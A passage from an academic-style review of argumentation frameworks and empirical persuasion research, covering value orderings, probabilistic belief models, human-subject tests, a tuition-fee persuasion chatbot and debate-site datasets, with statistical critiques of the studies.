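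Both methods can contradict what most members think. Suppose three raters judge the city-centre arguments. The first ranks safety first, then liberty, then trade; the second ranks liberty first, then safety, then trade; and the third ranks trade first, then safety, then liberty. Two raters put safety above liberty and two put it above trade, so the group's ordering has safety first and the group rejects A. The group also rejects A if it votes on each attack, because a majority lets B's attack on A succeed and blocks C's attack on B. Yet the second and third raters both accept A, for different reasons.

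In other cases, voting on attacks gives a result that no ordering of the values could justify. Suppose three arguments, one for each value, all attack one another. From highest to lowest, one rater ranks the values liberty, safety, trade; another ranks them safety, trade, liberty; and the third ranks them trade, liberty, safety. By two to one, liberty beats safety, safety beats trade, and trade beats liberty. Lisowski and colleagues use the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to show that changing the voting rule doesn't fully solve this. With three or more values, any rule whose result always fits some ordering has at least one of three defects: it ignores unanimous agreement about an attack, lets opinions about other attacks affect the decision on a given attack, or always follows the same rater.

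*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) accepts only arguments in every member's grounded extension, rather than using a vote. The three raters in the city-centre example would agree only on C, so the council still wouldn't know whether to let cars in. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) measures how far agents with different orderings agree, and how much each value contributes to their disagreement. To predict what share of raters will accept an argument, it's better to work out each rater's verdict separately and count the results than to combine their orderings.

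### Degrees of belief

In *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) give each argument a degree of belief between 0 and 1 instead of an IN or OUT label. They want to predict how people will respond, and people needn't follow the principles of rational acceptance behind those labels. A rater believes an argument if the degree is above 0.5 and disbelieves it if the degree is below 0.5. *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information* (2014) links this approach to Dung's by collecting the arguments that a person believes above 0.5 into an "epistemic extension". With suitable restrictions on the beliefs, these sets coincide with the ones Dung defined.

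The full model gives a probability to every possible set of arguments, and the belief in A is the sum of the probabilities of the sets that contain A. Suppose a rater gives 0.5 to the set with A alone, 0.3 to A and B together, 0.1 to B alone and 0.1 to neither. Their belief in A is 0.8 and their belief in B is 0.4. The number of sets doubles with each new argument. Hadoux and colleagues' smaller graph, about university fees, had 106 arguments and so about 8 × 10³¹ sets, so they stored only one belief per argument. *Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (2019) looks for restricted versions of the full model in which updating stays fast.

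When a rater hears a counterargument that they believe above 0.5, the model multiplies their belief in the original argument by one minus their belief in the counterargument. Suppose B counters A, C counters B, and a rater starts with a belief of 0.8 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.7 in C. After the rater hears B, their belief in A falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. After they hear C, their belief in B falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18. Since the rater no longer believes B, the model raises their belief in A by the distance from 0.32 to 1, multiplied by one minus their new belief in B, which gives 0.32 + 0.82 × 0.68 ≈ 0.88.

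That is higher than the 0.8 the rater started with, although Hadoux and colleagues wanted a defended argument to recover only partly. Their worked example has the same three starting beliefs, plus a fourth argument that has no effect, and ends at 0.71. It does so because it lets B recover to 0.426 even though the rater still believes C, which their written rule doesn't allow. The rule also changes belief in A suddenly when belief in B passes 0.5, and few people can be so sensitive to a difference of 0.01. A rater who believes B at exactly 0.5 keeps a belief of 0.8 in A, while one who believes B at 0.51 drops to about 0.39.

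The starting beliefs can come from a survey of similar people. For the claim that everyone should contribute to university education because it is an investment in the country's economy, Hadoux and colleagues found that a single bell-shaped curve couldn't describe the answers, so they fitted two overlapping groups. One has 85 percent of the weight and centers on 0.5. The other lies mostly near 0 or 1. The overall average of about 0.46 would make the population look mildly doubtful and hide the minority with strong views.

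*Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hunter) describes a persuasion system that updates its model of the user during the dialogue. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (Hunter, Polberg and Thimm, 2018) adds positive influences between arguments. In Dung's graphs, one argument can help another only by attacking its attackers, so a reason for letting drivers in, such as that buses don't run at night, would have no arrow to A.

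### Concerns

A rater can believe an argument without caring about it. Hadoux and colleagues imagine a volunteer raising money for a hospital who stops a passerby, probably a professor. The professor may be equally convinced that donations fund cancer research and that they fund hearing equipment, but care more about the research. In their model, each argument can raise or address several concerns, and each person ranks them. The concerns in their university fees study included student finances, fairness and employment.

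The ranking affects which arguments the system chooses. At each turn, the system compares the concerns behind the arguments it uses with the concerns behind those it passes over. The dialogue's concern score falls to the extent that people in a reference population prefer the concerns it passed over. The system multiplies this score by the predicted final belief in the claim it is arguing for, so a concern score of 0.75 and a predicted belief of 0.8 give 0.6.

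The 0.6 is a score for comparing possible dialogues and doesn't predict what the rater will believe. The rule for updating beliefs doesn't use the rater's concerns. If a rater believes two replies to B equally, the model predicts the same final belief in A whichever reply they hear, even if only one addresses something they care about. The system still ranks that reply higher, on the assumption that it works better.

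### What the models leave out

The value-based model does not account for wording. "Cars injure pedestrians" and "a driver hit a six-year-old here in May" both promote safety, so the model predicts the same response to each. A researcher using degrees of belief could measure belief in each sentence separately, but would have to ask about every new version. Neither model includes the speaker, although the same claim about lost trade may sound different coming from a shop owner than from a road safety charity. Hadoux and colleagues say emotional responses are worth studying but do not study them.

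A value ordering also ignores how much each value is affected. Under the model, someone who ranks safety first must reject A even if cars injure only one pedestrian every ten years. Few people think like that, and a rater may rank safety first on a questionnaire but still accept a small risk for a large gain in liberty. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* lets each agent judge how strongly a claim promotes or violates a value, and set a threshold below which the effect doesn't matter to them. People may also have no value ordering before the discussion. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2005) describe dialogues in which preferences between values emerge as the participants argue.

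Letting drivers in might promote both liberty and trade, but Bench-Capon's map allows only one value per argument. Other researchers have extended it to several, though a ranking of safety, liberty and trade still doesn't show whether liberty and trade together outweigh safety. The one-value assumption may fit texts by language models especially badly. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) compares AI-generated debates with matching human ones, treating each debate as a distribution of appeals to many values. In its illustration, the AI debate appeals to a wide range of values, while the human one centers on benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

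Raters may also disagree with the researcher about which value an argument promotes. Lisowski and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on these labels, and admit that people in real disputes often don't. Suppose a liberty-first rater thinks B also promotes liberty, because children can't walk around freely among cars. For this rater, A and B promote the same value, so B's attack on A succeeds. If the rater ranks liberty above trade, C's attack on B fails, and the rater rejects A. The researcher, who labeled B "safety", would have counted this rater among A's most reliable supporters.

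## Tests of formal models on human participants

Researchers who propose rules for argument graphs have usually defended them with invented examples and their own intuitions. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) notes that someone can often find another example with the same graph for which the rule gives an odd answer. Rahwan and colleagues proposed testing how people judge such arguments. Other researchers have since run similar tests of degrees of belief, concerns and value orderings.

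### Does a defended argument recover?

Rahwan and colleagues wrote short sets of arguments such as these:

- A: Mary doesn't limit her phone use, so she has a large phone bill.
- B: Mary has a speech disorder, so she limits her phone use.
- C: Mary is a singer, so she doesn't have a speech disorder.

B contradicts A's premise, and C contradicts B's premise. As in the traffic example, A is accepted again under Dung's rules once C defeats B. Researchers call this reinstatement. Rahwan and colleagues found that C made people more willing to accept A again, but less willing than when nobody had raised B. Hadoux and colleagues cite this result as their reason for wanting a defended argument to recover only partly.

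Unlike IN and OUT labels, degrees of belief can represent a partial recovery. But the average doesn't show why A failed to recover fully. Some people who stutter can sing fluently, so a rater might doubt that C refutes B. Another might trust an argument less once anyone has attacked it, however the dispute turns out. Or most raters may have gone back to accepting A completely while a few never did. Anyone building an audience model would need to know which of these happened, because each implies something different about the next rater.

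In a harder case, two arguments defend a third but contradict each other. Argument A is that Cody doesn't fly and so can't escape by flying. Argument B is that Cody is a bird and therefore flies. Argument C is that Cody is a rabbit, and D is that he is a cat, so each implies that he isn't a bird. Because C and D attack each other, the grounded extension is empty. Both preferred extensions contain A, since B is defeated whether Cody is a rabbit or a cat. The philosopher John Horty reported in 2002 that most people he showed such an example were suspicious of the conclusion. Rahwan and colleagues found instead that A recovered about as well as it did in the simpler chain, which favors preferred extensions over the grounded one.

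### Sixty arguments about buried treasure

Many of the proposed rules give the same results on such small graphs. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*, used twelve graphs with three to eight arguments each, 60 arguments in all. They asked 61 undergraduates to imagine an island where some of the inhabitants lie about buried treasure. In one argument, Greg says that Hans is not trustworthy and that there is treasure in front of the well. This attacks any argument that relies on Hans's word. Because the island was imaginary, the students couldn't use real-world knowledge to judge the arguments.

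Each student marked every argument in six graphs as "accept", "reject" or "undecided", and could see a drawing of the attacks. They answered alone, discussed the arguments in groups of about three, and then answered alone again. Cramer and Guillaume compared these final answers with six rules, including the grounded and preferred ones and a rule called CF2.

CF2 differs from the preferred rule mainly in how it treats loops. Suppose three islanders accuse each other in a circle, all three also accuse Dan, and Dan accuses Eve. Each of the three can be defended only by the person they accuse, so the preferred rule leaves all five arguments undecided. CF2 picks as many arguments from the loop as it can without picking two that conflict, which here means any one of the three. Whichever it picks defeats Dan's argument, so CF2 rejects his and accepts Eve's.

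The table shows the percentage of answers that each rule predicted correctly.

| Rule | All 61 students | 49 coherent students | 27 coherent students who departed from the grounded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0 | 82.8 | 73.1 |
| CF2 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 79.8 |
| Preferred | 68.4 | 75.2 | 73.7 |
| Best of the other three | 68.4 | 74.2 | 74.9 |

All six rules did much better than the 33 percent expected from random ticking, but that baseline is easy to beat. The grounded rule left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so someone who ticked "undecided" every time would agree with it on 80 percent of them without considering any attacks. Cramer and Guillaume suspected that some students did something like this. They first set aside 12 students whose answers often didn't fit together, for example because they accepted both an argument and its attacker. Of the remaining 49, 22 never gave a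 coherent answer that differed from the grounded rule. CF2 was the best predictor of the other 27 students' answers.

The grounded rule was bound to do worse among students selected for departing from it. But that selection doesn't explain why CF2 beat the preferred rule by six points, so CF2 may well describe how the more persistent students reasoned. CF2 failed on a graph with a loop of six arguments, where it also accepts two arguments from opposite sides of the loop without the others that would defend them. The 27 students' judgments of two arguments in that graph fit the preferred rule better.

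In an earlier study with three simpler graphs about real things, Cramer and Guillaume found that the grounded rule did worse than both CF2 and the preferred rule. They think the longer puzzles led more people to fall back on "undecided". If so, the best rule depends on both who is judging an argument and how much effort it takes to judge.

These conditions favored any graph-based rule. The students saw the arrows, had no stake in the outcome, and followed an instruction to trust every islander unless they had a good reason not to. About a quarter of their answers still differed from the best rule's predictions.

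### Raters who see a different graph

Listeners usually have to work out for themselves which arguments attack which. Polberg and Hunter (2018), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, note that listeners who fill in unstated premises differently may disagree about which arguments conflict. Polberg and Hunter argue that models need degrees of belief and "bipolar" graphs, which have arrows for support as well as attack. Hadoux and colleagues cite the pair's experiments as evidence that Dung's rules can predict people's judgments poorly.

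*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* (Bodanza and Freidin, 2023) reviews several other tests. Rosenfeld and Kraus found that a substantial share of people accepted arguments that attacked each other, which all of Dung's rules forbid. Some of those people may have wanted to look impartial. In a later study of more than 1,000 people, on subjects such as the death penalty and flu vaccination, Rosenfeld and Kraus used machine learning to predict which arguments people would choose. It predicted well, especially when they included how closely related the arguments were. An existing theory of bipolar graphs predicted those choices badly. Support arrows may therefore describe the disputes people have in mind without predicting which arguments they will accept.

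When the topic is real, people can also bring in arguments that the researcher left out. Cerutti and colleagues, whose work Bodanza and Freidin also review, found that people mostly agreed with a cautious formal rule but departed from it where they seemed to be using what they already knew about the topic. These departures matter most for predicting how audiences will respond, because raters differ in what they know.

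### A chatbot that argues about tuition fees

Hadoux and colleagues tested whether information about an audience helps a system persuade. They wrote 146 arguments about the £9,000 annual fee that most British universities charged students, using material from newspapers and online forums. They arranged the arguments in two overlapping graphs, one for abolishing the fee and one for keeping it.

They surveyed people recruited online to describe the audience, using different people for each task. They split the arguments into 13 groups and had 80 people rate how far they agreed with each argument in a group. They put arguments that attacked one another in separate groups so that people would judge each one on its own. At least 40 people per group then said which concerns each argument raised or addressed, choosing up to three from a list. Another 110 people ranked the concerns, on average putting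 education first, student well-being second and government finances last.

These 110 people also took a ten-item personality test and gave their age, sex, student status and number of children. Hadoux and colleagues used the answers to build a decision tree for each pair of concerns, which sorts people into groups through a series of questions. The tree for the economy and fairness, for example, sorts people by how conscientious and how neurotic they are, then estimates how many in each group rank the economy above fairness. The system could then predict a new person's ranking without asking for it.

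There were too many possible dialogues to compare them all, so the system chose each reply using Monte Carlo Tree Search, a sampling method that AlphaGo also used to choose moves in the board game Go. The system simulated 1,000 continuations of the dialogue. In each one, it tried a reply, predicted the person's response, and continued to the end, then scored the result on concerns and predicted belief. It concentrated its simulations on promising replies and used the one with the best results. Choosing a reply took between half a second and five seconds.

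To predict a person's response, the system drew their belief in each available counterargument from the survey data. It ranked the counterarguments the person seemed to believe, using those beliefs and the concerns, and assumed that the person might not state all of them.

In the experiment, participants used a slider from −3 to 3 to say how far they opposed or supported abolishing the fee. They couldn't choose 0, and the system then argued for the other side. A participant who heard that universities should keep the fee could tick one or more listed reasons for disagreeing, such as that the fee was unfair or left students in debt, or tick that none applied. After the dialogue, participants used the slider again. Hadoux and colleagues analyzed responses from 126 people who talked to this tailored system and 119 who talked to one that used the same graphs but picked its counterarguments at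 random.

### Did the tailoring help?

Positive changes in this table are toward the side the system argued for.

| | Tailored system | Random system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean belief change | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved toward the system's side | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Moved away | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Mean change in complete dialogues | 0.165 (104 people) | 0.203 (77 people) |
| Mean change in incomplete dialogues | 0.152 (22 people) | 0.022 (42 people) |

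Hadoux and colleagues call the results modest but conclude that the tailored system was better, because only its before-and-after change was statistically significant. This doesn't follow, because two changes of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. They needed to test the difference between the systems, which was 0.023 points on a six-point scale, and they report no such test.

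The published averages show that the difference between the two systems would not have passed a significance test. Ignoring direction, people moved by an average of 0.308 points with the tailored system and 0.321 with the random one. Individual changes must therefore have varied enough to give the difference between the systems a standard error of at least 0.035. To be significant at the usual threshold, the difference would have had to be about 0.07, three times what the study found.

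The contrast in significance also seems to be partly an artifact. For people who heard the case for abolition from the random system, the reported result is *t* = −1.63 with *p* = 0.94. Those numbers fit a one-sided test for movement *against* abolition, although the system was arguing for it. If so, movement toward abolition would have cancelled movement away from it when Hadoux and colleagues pooled everyone. This would explain why the random system's overall *p*-value was 0.84 even though more people moved toward the system's side than away from it.

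The problem doesn't arise among the roughly four-fifths of participants who heard the case for keeping the fee. Their mean change was 0.146 with the tailored system (*p* = 0.004) and 0.094 with the random one (*p* = 0.16). This difference of about a twentieth of a point is the best evidence for tailoring in the study. Some of the change with either system may also be drift in people's answers, since the experiment had no control group that talked to a chatbot about something else.

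A dialogue counted as complete if the system had answered every counterargument the participant chose and the participant never rejected a claim for a reason missing from the list. In a complete dialogue, the system's claim is always in the grounded extension, so Dung's rules declare the system the winner. They would have predicted that all 181 people in complete dialogues accepted the claim. In fact, 67 of them ended up less favorable to it than they had started, and another 18 didn't move. Hadoux and colleagues acknowledge this failure, and it counts against using the graph alone to predict persuasion on a subject that people already have opinions about. (They also write that 55.77 percent of the tailored system's users moved its way, but their tables show that this figure covers only the complete dialogues.)

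The random system did better than the tailored one in complete dialogues and much worse in incomplete ones. More of its dialogues were incomplete (35 percent against 17 percent), mainly because it more often left a participant's argument unanswered. If the random system had completed the same share of its dialogues as the tailored one, and its mean changes for complete and incomplete dialogues had stayed the same, its overall average would have been about 0.17, slightly higher than the tailored system's. This calculation is rough because participants' choices also affected whether a dialogue was complete, but it suggests that answering people's objections may have mattered more than choosing the answers to suit them.

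The experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring arguments to each person from the effect of choosing good ones. The belief survey described the British public in general, and the system didn't ask participants how far they believed its arguments. Its only information about each person was their side, the counterarguments they ticked, and the personality and demographic answers that it fed into the decision trees. It could have beaten random selection just by choosing arguments that most people believe. A third group that talked to the same system, but with somebody else's profile, could have shown whether the personal information helped.

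Hadoux and colleagues also did not report how close each participant's final belief was to the one their model predicted. Their results are therefore little evidence of whether the rule for updating beliefs is accurate. A system can choose persuasive replies with a poor model of belief change, as long as the model ranks the replies in roughly the right order.

### Using concerns alone

Hadoux and colleagues also summarize two experiments that used participants' concerns but did not predict their beliefs. In *Comfort or Safety?* (2019), Hadoux and Hunter tested a system that answered each argument with the available counterargument whose concern the person was thought to care about most. In a study with 100 participants, this system was more persuasive than one that chose at random. If half of the participants used each system, the study would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference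 of about 0.56 standard deviations, which is large for a short conversation about a public issue. Studies of that size tend to overestimate the differences they detect.

Lisa Chalaguine and Hunter used concerns differently in *A Persuasive Chatbot Using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns* (2020). Participants typed their own arguments about university fees instead of ticking a list. The chatbot found the closest match among more than 1,000 arguments the researchers had collected from the public, and replied with a counterargument that seemed to address the same concern. Hadoux and colleagues report that this was effective.

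Here the audience model came from what the person had just said. If someone types that graduates can't afford a house, a chatbot can guess their concern fairly easily without knowing their neuroticism score. But a reply about that concern also answers the person more directly, so people may have found it persuasive because it was relevant to their objection, whatever they cared about most. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare two equally relevant replies, only one of which addresses a concern that the person ranks highly.

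### Values without attacks

In the same 2021 paper, Hadoux and colleagues wrote that nobody had evaluated value-based frameworks empirically. Bodanza and Freidin have since done so in four experiments, which they believe are the first to test the frameworks' basic assumptions on ordinary people. The participants were students with no background in logic or argumentation theory.

The first experiment gave 64 students at an Argentine university a version of the insulin case, with a woman called Martina in Hal's place. The students considered four arguments:

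- A: Martina may go in and use Carla's insulin, because her life depends on it.
- B: She may not, because that infringes Carla's property.
- C: She may if she replaces the insulin afterwards.
- D: She may, and needn't replace it, because she is too poor.

Bodanza and Freidin asked which rights each argument promoted and whether life or property mattered more in this situation. They also asked which arguments were incompatible, which defeated which others, and which won the debate. They avoided the word "attack" because it might have suggested something about the speakers' intentions.

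One natural way to model the case is to have B attack A, C attack B and D attack C, with A and D promoting life and B and C promoting property. The table compares the value-based model's predictions with those of a much simpler rule: people accept the arguments that promote the value they rank first.

| Value ranked first | Value-based model | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| Life | A, B, D | A, D |
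| Property | A, C, D | B, C |

In the model, people who put life first accept B as a sound reason, though one overridden by life, because D defeats C, the only argument that attacks B. People who put property first still accept A, because C defeats B. They also accept both C and D, even though C requires Martina to replace the insulin and D excuses her. A and D are objectively acceptable, so everyone should agree on them.

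Across the four experiments, Bodanza and Freidin found that people's choices fit the simpler rule better. People tended to accept arguments that promoted values they considered important, regardless of which arguments they thought attacked or defeated others. They didn't often accept an argument that went against their values, even when it was acceptable under every ordering in the model.

These results count against Bench-Capon's model as a description of people, but they give some support to predicting audiences from their values. The importance that people attach to different values, which Bench-Capon took from Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, helped to explain which arguments they accepted, but the graph of attacks between arguments, which he took from Dung, did not. A campaigner would lose little by ignoring the graph and asking which values each argument promotes and how much each listener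 cares about them.

The direction of influence between values and verdicts is less certain. Bodanza and Freidin found that people often changed how important they considered a value when they leaned toward a particular conclusion. A student who wants Martina to have the insulin because she feels sorry for her may therefore say that life matters more than property in this case. Her values would then match her verdict without having produced it. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring values days earlier, on an unrelated subject.

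The students also often thought that an argument promoted several values, some more strongly than others. Chalaguine and colleagues reported in 2018 that different people tend to assign the same or similar values to an argument. These findings are compatible, since people may agree that an argument promotes both life and property. Bodanza and Freidin suggest two ways to give an argument more than one value in Bench-Capon's model.

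Suppose an argument for letting drivers into a city centre promotes both liberty and trade, and an argument about safety attacks it. In the first version of the model, the attack fails only if one of the values behind the attacked argument outranks every value behind the attacker, so it succeeds if a rater puts safety first. The second version calculates each argument's strength by multiplying how far it promotes each value by the importance of that value, and adding up the results. If that rater gives safety an importance of 5, liberty 4 and trade 3, and each argument promotes its values fully, the argument for drivers has a strength of 7 and the argument about safety a strength of 5, so the attack fails.

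The weighted version can therefore add values together, which an ordering cannot do. It also needs many more numbers, and researchers could make it fit almost any verdicts by adjusting those numbers afterwards. Because Bodanza and Freidin devised both versions in response to their results, other researchers would have to test them on new raters, with the weights measured beforehand.

None of the experiments described here used arguments written by a language model. A model could write several versions of an argument that reach the same conclusion by appealing to different values. One group of raters could identify the values each version promotes. A second group could state their own priorities and judge the versions some days later. If the simpler rule is right, the second group's priorities should predict which version each of them accepts, and adding a counterargument that appeals to a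 value they rank low should make little difference.

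## Evidence from debate records and argument ratings

Most tests of formal models involved at most a few hundred people, who judged arguments that researchers had picked. Debate websites hold far more material. Strangers have argued there about thousands of subjects, and other users have recorded who they thought won or whether they changed their minds. Some users also filled in profiles, so researchers can check whether information about the reader helps predict the outcome.

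### What the sites record

On debate.org, two users argued for and against a claim, such as that preschool is a waste of time, in up to five rounds, and any other user could vote. Durmus and Cardie collected 67,315 of these debates for *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (2018), along with 198,759 votes and information on 36,294 users. The voting form asked which side the voter agreed with before and after the debate. It also asked which debater behaved better, wrote more correctly, used more reliable sources and made more convincing arguments. Each answer earned points for a debater, with the most for convincing arguments, and the debater with the higher total won. On their profiles, users could state their age, income, religion and politics, and their positions on "big issues" such as abortion and the death penalty. The site has closed, but researchers still use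 its data. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024), for example, tests whether language models can predict the votes.

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, a user posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster gives a "delta" to any comment that changed their view. *Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness* (Al-Khatib, Völske and colleagues, 2020) reproduces an exchange in which a poster proposes that cars should have an apologetic horn as well as an angry one. Another user replies that drivers already say sorry by blinking their hazard lights. The poster hadn't known this and gives the reply a delta.

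A delta is better evidence than the poll answers that Graham and Coppock criticized, because the poster stated a view beforehand and has to name the comment that changed it. But a delta doesn't record how much the view changed, so a small concession looks the same as a complete reversal. It also provides no information about people who read the comment without replying.

### Does it help to know the voter?

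Durmus and Cardie tried to predict individual votes in two tasks. The first used debates between people of different religious views, such as an atheist and a Christian, and voters who shared one of those views and had changed their stance during the debate. The model had to predict which debater convinced each voter. The second used debates between a liberal and a conservative, and included liberal and conservative voters whether or not they had changed their minds. The model had to predict which debater each voter gave more points.

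The text features included length, politeness, swear words, questions and links. The reader features were whether the voter shared each debater's ideology and how similar their positions on the big issues were. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for the best set of features of each kind.

| Task | Always guessing the commoner side | Text only | Reader only | Both | Gain from adding the reader to the text |
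|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who changed the voter's stance? (religion) | 56.1 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 1.0 |
| Who changed the voter's stance? (all topics) | 57.3 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 4.7 |
| Who got more points? (politics) | 50.9 | 59.6 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 22.2 |
| Who got more points? (all topics) | 51.8 | 56.9 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 18.3 |

Points depend heavily on the reader's side. The 80.4 percent accuracy in politics comes only from knowing whether the voter shares a debater's ideology. Replacing word counts with a better model of the text could not close the gap in these debates, because a model that sees only the text has to make the same prediction for everyone who voted on a debate. Durmus and Cardie calculated that no such model could be right more than 75.4 percent of the time, which is less often than a guess based on shared ideology alone.

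For changed stances, the gain is much smaller. In the religion debates, two features of the text (personal pronouns and the emotional tone of words) predicted changes exactly as well as the voter's religion did, and combining religion with text features raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Since Durmus and Cardie tried many combinations of features and reported those that beat the baseline, a gain that small could easily be luck. They conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language, which their results support well for the points voters awarded but weakly for changes of stance.

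The objection about crude text features is also stronger here, because a perfect text-only model could have reached 93 percent in the religion debates and 96 percent across all topics. Descriptions of text have improved since 2018. In *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize causal, empirical, emotional and moral arguments. Adding the classifier's labels to a language model improved predictions of persuasion on five data sets.

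Ignoring differences between readers can also mislead researchers about which features of a text matter. When Durmus and Cardie used text alone, personal pronouns helped predict who convinced a voter, but they stopped helping once the model included the voter's religion.

*Persuasion of the Undecided* (Longpre et al., 2019) compared debate.org voters who began undecided with those who switched sides. Information about the voter was more useful for predicting which side persuaded undecided voters than which side persuaded switchers. This makes sense if undecided voters tend to move toward the position their profile suggests, while people who switch have often moved away from it.

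### Favoring one's own side

A conservative may give a conservative debater more points because the debater's arguments start from premises the voter accepts, as Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca would expect, or because the voter is rewarding their own side. Voters on debate.org could easily favor their own side because they could see the debaters' profiles. The marks for spelling might help separate the two explanations, since a debater's spelling shouldn't depend on whether they share the voter's politics. If voters also gave their own side higher marks for spelling, loyalty would have to explain at least part of the effect.

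Popularity may matter too. Al-Khatib and colleagues cite a later study by the same pair in which debaters' social interactions on the site were crucial for predicting their success. *Debatrix* (2024) draws on DebateArt, where voters must explain their decisions in detail and experienced moderators supervise them. These rules probably discourage the most blatant favoritism, but most people can still find reasons to vote for their own side.

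Voters also choose which debates to read. If Christians mostly vote on debates about scripture and atheists on debates about what schools should teach, their votes may differ because the debates differ. Profiles are also optional, and nobody checks them. Only 740 users called themselves liberal or conservative and never declined to state a position on the big issues. Their labels seem meaningful, because Durmus and Cardie could use those positions to tell liberals from conservatives 92 percent of the time. But people who complete a long political profile on a debating site are probably more partisan than the average reader, so the 22-point gain may well be larger than it would be elsewhere.

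### Inferring traits from old posts

Al-Khatib and colleagues had no self-reported religion or politics for ChangeMyView users, so they inferred what they could from the users' other activity on Reddit. They inferred interests from the forums where people posted, and beliefs from how positively people wrote about subjects with a Wikipedia article. They estimated personality by running the first 1,000 words of each user's posts through software that counts words associated with particular traits.

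They first predicted whether a comment had earned a delta, where guessing would be right about half the time. In their own collection of more than 65,000 discussions, a model that used only words was right 57.7 percent of the time, and adding interests, beliefs and traits raised that to 61.1 percent. In an older and smaller collection, the same additions raised accuracy only from 60.4 to 61.6 percent. An earlier model, based mainly on how much a comment's wording overlapped with the original post's, had reached 70 percent on that older collection.

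Even the 3.4-point gain can't come from knowing the reader alone. For each comment with a delta, Al-Khatib and colleagues looked for a comment of similar length without one in the same discussion. The poster is the same for both comments, so the poster's traits alone can't show which one won. The useful information must include the commenter's traits or how similar the two people are. Some commenters may argue better than others.

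Al-Khatib and colleagues' second task concerns the reader alone. The model was given an original post and its author's traits, and predicted whether the author would give a delta to anyone. They measured success by the chance that the model would correctly rank a random pair of posters, one who gave a delta and one who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.52 using the words of the post and 0.62 using personality traits. In an earlier study, people who read the posts did no better than chance.

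So something in how people write is related to whether they will say they changed their minds, but it is hard to tell what, because each trait correlates only slightly with the outcome. Among the five standard personality traits, agreeableness has the largest correlation, at 0.075. A poster who gives no delta may be stubborn, but may also have received poor replies or stopped reading them. All of these people had also asked strangers to change their minds, unlike most readers of a campaign leaflet.

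### Personality and emotional arguments

In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Stephanie Lukin and colleagues gave a ten-item personality test to 637 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants used a slider to state their beliefs on questions such as whether the death penalty should be allowed. They then read a text about the subject and moved the slider again with the text still in front of them.

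Some texts were balanced summaries by professional writers. Others were short exchanges from an online forum that earlier raters had judged strongly factual or strongly emotional. In one factual exchange, someone answers a claim about the cost of executions by saying that the room and table are reusable and the drugs cost Texas $86.08. In an emotional one, someone replies that a person who breaks into your home and threatens your family deserves at least serious injury.

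The average change was 0.51 points for people who started fairly neutral and 0.43 for those who started within half a point of either end of the scale. These averages probably ignore direction, since all of them are positive even though the summaries gave both sides and there is no obvious reason for people to move one way. If so, a participant who tries to repeat their first answer but sets the slider half a point off counts as having changed by half a point, and the average will be above zero even if the text persuaded nobody. The gap between neutral and entrenched people may also be partly due to the limits of the scale, since someone at the end can only move inward.

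Comparing the texts with each other is safer, because careless answers should be about equally common after each. The balanced summaries changed people's views more than either kind of exchange did. Lukin and colleagues found no sign that neutral and entrenched people responded best to different kinds of text. As with arguments D and E in the earlier example, one group was easier to persuade overall. Al-Khatib and colleagues nevertheless summarize the study as finding that emotional exchanges convinced entrenched people.

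Lukin and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict whether someone would move far toward "no", far toward "yes", or neither. Adding the five personality scores raised its accuracy from 57 to 58 percent for the summaries, from 49 to 50 for factual exchanges and from 53 to 56 for emotional ones. They preferred F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses members of a category or puts the wrong people in it. On that measure the gain for emotional exchanges looks larger, from 0.44 to 0.56.

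The paper's evidence doesn't support its best-known claim, that conscientious, open and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments. Knowing each of these traits improved the classifier's predictions for emotional exchanges, but this doesn't show the direction of the effect. If open people had been unusually hard to move with an emotional argument, knowing how open someone was would have helped just as much. To support the claim, researchers would have to compare the average belief change of people who score high and low on each trait. Later papers, including *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, have repeated the claim.

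### What a pooled rating loses

Many data sets give each text a single score and treat disagreement between raters as error. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) built one such data set, PERSUASIVE-PAIRS, for *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*. Each of its 2,697 pairs consists of a short text from a source such as a news site, an election debate or ChangeMyView, and a version that a language model rewrote to sound more or less persuasive. For each pair, three raters chose the text with more persuasive language and said whether it was marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive. Each rating is a value from −3 to 3, excluding zero, and the pair's score is the mean of the three ratings.

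The scores measure a style of writing, not its effect on readers' beliefs. A mean near zero is also ambiguous, as Pauli and colleagues point out. Ratings of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, and the raters saw hardly any difference. Ratings of 3, 1 and −3 have the same average, but two of those raters had strong and opposite opinions.

Researchers usually report how far raters agree with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha:

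α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

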